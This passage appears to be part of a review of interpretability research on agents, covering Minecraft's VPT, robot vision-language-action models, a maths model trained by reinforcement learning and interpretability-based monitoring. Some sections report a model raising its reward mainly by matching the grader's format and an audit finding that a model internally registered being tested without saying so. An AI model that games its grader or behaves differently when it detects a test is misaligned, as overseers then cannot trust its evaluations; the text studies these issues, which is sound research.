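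The choice of measure may exaggerate this result, since neither probabilities nor log probabilities, which Jucys and colleagues also tried, change much when an action is nearly certain. Log odds, which Jenner and colleagues used for Leela, would show whether a head contributes as much to nearly certain decisions as to uncertain ones.

VPT's memory covers 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, although it takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. Its heads attend mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier key frames, such as the one in which a block breaks or a message about a new tool appears. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the key frames help the agent recognise which stage of the task it has reached, but they call this speculative. When they erased the memory at every step, the agent struggled to chop a single log and crafted nothing. This shows that VPT needs its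 memory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the key frames. An analyst could do that by blocking attention to those frames alone, as Fang and Rajan did with recorded transitions.

Not every attention pattern reflects what is on the screen. One head mostly attends to every fourth frame, and it kept doing so when the researchers gave the model the same image 1,000 times.

Their most striking finding came from a behavioural experiment in which they placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and kept it there with invisible barriers. VPT punched the villager to death in about 30% of episodes, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. The idea for the experiment came from the fact that vision models often rely on misleading cues, not from anything the researchers saw in an attention head. The mistake may well arise in the convolutional encoder, which their ablations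 did not touch. When they allowed VPT to attack only if it was at least 99% certain, it left the villager alone but got stuck trying to dig.

Testing how an edit affects VPT's behaviour takes a lot of computation because the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution. An analyst needs about 180 episodes of each version to distinguish a killing rate of 30% from one of 40% by two standard errors. At 15 minutes of processor time per episode, one ablation takes 45 hours. Jucys and colleagues therefore compared action probabilities on recorded frames, which is much faster but can't show how an edit changes what the agent sees next.

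### Robot models that predict movements as words

A vision-language-action model starts as a model of images and text. Its developers then train it to output robot movements from camera images and a written instruction, mainly by imitating demonstrations. Some of these models, including OpenVLA and π0-FAST, represent movements with rarely used tokens from the vocabulary, and a program converts the predicted tokens into robot commands. The residual stream still leads to a logit for each of these tokens, so an analyst can split the logits as in a language model.

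Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this path to label neurons. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. The dot products of wᵢ with the unembedding vectors show which tokens the neuron makes more likely. The researchers looked at ten random neurons in each layer and counted a neuron as readable if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. Readable neurons were about as common after robot training as before, even though the trained model outputs only movement tokens.

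They then chose groups of neurons whose top tokens suggested an idea such as "fast" or "slow", and fixed the activations of each group at a constant value. They ran OpenVLA in simulation on ten tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. Fixing the "fast" groups moved the robot's hand 27.73% further on average than fixing the "slow" groups. This compares two edits with each other, so it doesn't show that the "fast" edit sped the robot up.

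The results on a real robot arm, with π0-FAST, suggest it may not have. The "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" resembled the unedited model. Groups of random neurons had little effect, so the labels helped the researchers choose neurons. In the speed test, however, the robot always carried out the unedited model's movements, and the researchers measured what the edited versions would have done at each step, so errors from the edits could not build up.

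The labels also don't show how the neurons affect movement. The robot model never outputs the word "slow", so a neuron that promotes this word must act in some other way. It may also raise the logits of certain movement tokens, or later layers may translate the idea into a movement. If later layers do this, edits to early layers should have strong effects, but editing "up" neurons in early layers moved the hand by only 0.007 on average, compared with 0.086 for late layers. Splitting the movement tokens' logits would show how much of the effect is direct.

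### An instruction that hardly changes the movement

These models have no return-to-go, but the instruction gives an analyst a similar input to vary. Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, kept the image and the robot's position fixed and changed only the instruction, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". They measured the difference between the two movements a and a′ as

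D = ‖(a − a′) / σ‖,

dividing each of the seven numbers in a movement by its usual spread σ. A change counted if D was larger than for 95% of rewordings that keep the same meaning.

Naming a different object changed OpenVLA's movement by this standard in only 6.8% of 600 cases. That is barely more often than rephrasing the request would, since the test is designed to count about 5% of harmless rewordings as changes. Another model, Octo, changed its movement in 42.7% of cases, which shows that the test can detect a response.

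Linear probes nevertheless identified the requested object perfectly in an early, a middle and the final layer of OpenVLA. A probe without the image did equally well, so the probes may have been detecting only the object's name. Jin and colleagues therefore also used instructions such as "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl", which require the image. On 180 test pairs, the probe was still perfect, compared with 59.4% accuracy when it had only the text. However, the movement changed in only 9.4% of the pairs.

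Finally, they patched layer 16 in 100 examples, copying activations from the run with the new instruction into the run with the old one. Actually changing the instruction changed 8% of movements, and the patch changed 7%. The patch shifted the movement towards the one for the new instruction in only 37% of cases.

Jin and colleagues call this result preliminary and do not conclude that the model ignores the information. Their caution is justified because most of the new instructions changed the movement no more than a rewording would, so the patch had almost nothing to restore. Bloom checked that the first decision transformer responded to the requested return before looking for the cause. A similar approach here would be to patch only examples where a new instruction clearly changes the movement, or to study Octo instead.

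### Movements without logits

Newer robot models often pass what the vision-language model has computed to an action expert, a second transformer that outputs continuous numbers. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both use one, trained by flow matching. During training, the program mixes a recorded movement x₁ with random noise x₀,

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

where t is between 0 and 1, and the expert learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ that leads from the noise to the movement. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in several small steps. With N equal steps, the result is

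movement = x₀ + (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N,

where each v is one predicted velocity.

This breaks the direct path in two places. First, the vision-language model contributes no term to the sum. It affects the movement only through the expert's attention layers, so an analyst can't multiply its final vector by anything to get a preference for left over right. Second, each step changes the input to the next. If the expert ends in a linear layer, an analyst can still split each velocity among the expert's components, but a component that contributes little in the first step may alter all the later ones. Recurrent networks present a similar problem.

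| Agent | What it outputs | What a direct split can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's one-layer agent | One logit per action | The whole choice |
| VPT | Probabilities for keys and mouse movements | The choice, from the image token onwards |
| OpenVLA, π0-FAST | Movement tokens | One token at a time |
| π0.5, GR00T N1.7 | Numbers refined over several steps | At most one step of the action expert |
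| Language-model agent | Text, including tool calls | One token at a time |

Patching still works if the analyst replaces the logit difference with another measure. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used the flow-matching loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted velocity and the one that leads to the recorded movement. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded robot tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction, naming an absent object, or deleting it.

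Patching every layer separately would have required many runs, so they mostly relied on attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the loss.

This method covers all layers with two forward passes and one backward pass. In both models, reversing a direction had the largest estimated effects in the early layers. For GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, so the model may not depend much on whether the object is there.

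Wulff and Cangelosi then checked the estimates by patching a selection of layers. The estimates agreed closely with the real effects in GR00T (correlation 0.946) but not in π0.5 (0.089), so testing the shortcut only on GR00T would have made it look more reliable than it is. In four of π0.5's layers, the estimated effect of reversing a direction was close to zero while the real effect was large.

Wulff and Cangelosi can use the loss to find where the instruction influences the movement, but not to tell whether the model understood it. The loss is always measured against the recorded movement, which followed the original instruction. If "left" becomes "right" and the robot correctly goes right, the loss rises just as it might if the robot made a mistake. Measuring how far the hand moves to the left or right would come closer to Bloom's comparison of "forward" with "right".

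### Reading a robot's progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found a practical use for π0.5's internal activity without explaining how the model works. They trained a linear probe on successful runs to predict the share of the task still to come, which is 1 at the start and 0 at the end. If a successful run takes μ steps on average, the warning score at step t is

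predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ).

A high score means that the robot has fallen behind schedule.

On 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the score was higher for a random failed run than for a random successful one 90.9% of the time. The figure was 78.8% for single moments and 78% on a real robot. Performance varied a lot between the real tasks, and the score was worse than guessing for pouring coffee beans. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans may be too small a visual change to show up in the activations.

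The score rises with time whatever the probe predicts, so a failed run may look suspicious only because it lasts longer. This probably doesn't explain most of the result, since the same method reached only 61% with activations from a video-based model that estimates robots' progress. Probes on π0.5 also did better than probes on the vision-language model it was built from, with 93% against 88% in this comparison, so robot training seems to make progress easier to read. But the researchers did not change the progress signal inside the network, so the signal may play no part in choosing movements. They also took it mainly from π0.5's vision-language model, which leaves the action expert unexplained.

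### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Many language models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this stage in a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to solve maths problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and needs no critic. The model did not use tools, so this is evidence about the training that language-model agents receive, not about the agents themselves.

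Separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features in arbitrary ways, which makes two stages of training hard to compare. Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its later versions. A feature then has the same direction throughout, and its change is simply

Δ = average activation after training − average activation before.

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change near the end of the network was more than four times the largest in layer 6. The features that became stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. Some features that responded to the objects and units in a problem became weaker.

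The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model. The table shows the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format, and the share that were in that format, correct or not.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with added features | 19.2% | 60.0% |
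| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Much of the early gain therefore came from presenting answers in a form that the grading program could read. Longer training also improved the reasoning, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Removing a set of arithmetic features clearly reduced the model's accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain. This is apparently because a fixed direction can switch on a format but can't reproduce a calculation, which has to change from one token to the next.

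### An action spread over many tokens

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command that a program then runs. If the command consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, its log probability is

log p(command) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

An analyst can split the logits behind every token of an action, but not every token is part of the decision. In a hypothetical example, an agent can either delete a file or ask the user first. Once it has written the first few tokens of the delete command, the rest follow almost automatically, and splitting their logits would mostly show how the model spells commands. If the agent has already written that the file is no longer needed, even the first token may be nearly certain, and the decision then lies somewhere in the earlier text.

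The same action can also take many forms. The agent could delete the file with a one-line command or a short program, so the probability of deletion is a sum over every text that would delete it, and there are too many to list. Over a longer task, the agent's later choices also depend on text returned by its tools, which the model did not write.

An analyst can still hold the earlier text fixed, find the first token where two possible actions differ, and compare the logits there. This is the closest equivalent to Bloom's method, but it explains only the last step of the decision. To measure how an edit affects the whole action, the analyst has to let the agent continue many times and count how often it takes each action, which requires the same kind of effort as with VPT.

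### Lessons from the small decision transformers

Searching for meaningful directions also works well in large models. Bloom and Bailey could reverse MemoryDT's turn by changing one direction, and researchers have since influenced a robot's speed and a language model's formatting in much the same way. Bloom and Bailey also compared each edit with a real change to the input, and the OpenVLA test shows that this is just as useful in large models. Examining the training signal, as Bloom did, is equally useful. MemoryDT copied useless actions that its teacher had learned from a bonus for exploring, and the maths model learned a format because its reward depended on it.

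Bloom could match single components to behaviours, but this did not hold for VPT, and none of these studies explains a behaviour from the weights. Size can't be the only reason, because VPT's transformer has four layers, just one more than MemoryDT's. VPT also recognises objects in a separate convolutional network, plays a far more varied game and is hard to put in the same situation twice. Bloom's readable inputs and small, easily edited world may have helped as much as the residual stream.

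### Complete explanations or readable summaries

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team followed in December with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes a shift towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. In Lindsey's view, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, and the risk that their written reasoning will reveal less as they solve more problems without writing out the steps.

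*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One language model turns a vector from the residual stream into a description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this. Training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

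The Jacobian lens, another reading tool, estimates how activity in a middle layer affects the final output. It averages the effects of small changes over many examples to give one matrix per layer. Unlike a direct split of the logits, the lens accounts for what later layers do with the information, but only on average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that give poor readings.

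Such tools suit language-model agents because they can be applied to any token, including those where the agent is forming a decision before it acts. They don't explain how the network computed what a vector contains, so they give a shallower account than Bloom sought. Lindsey's team already bases monitoring on them but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from a convolutional image classifier whose last layer once seemed almost unreadable. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If the hypothesis is right, the details of an architecture may matter more than whether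 it is convolutional or a transformer. Anyone analyzing an agent would still have to explain how readable neurons combine over a long series of actions.
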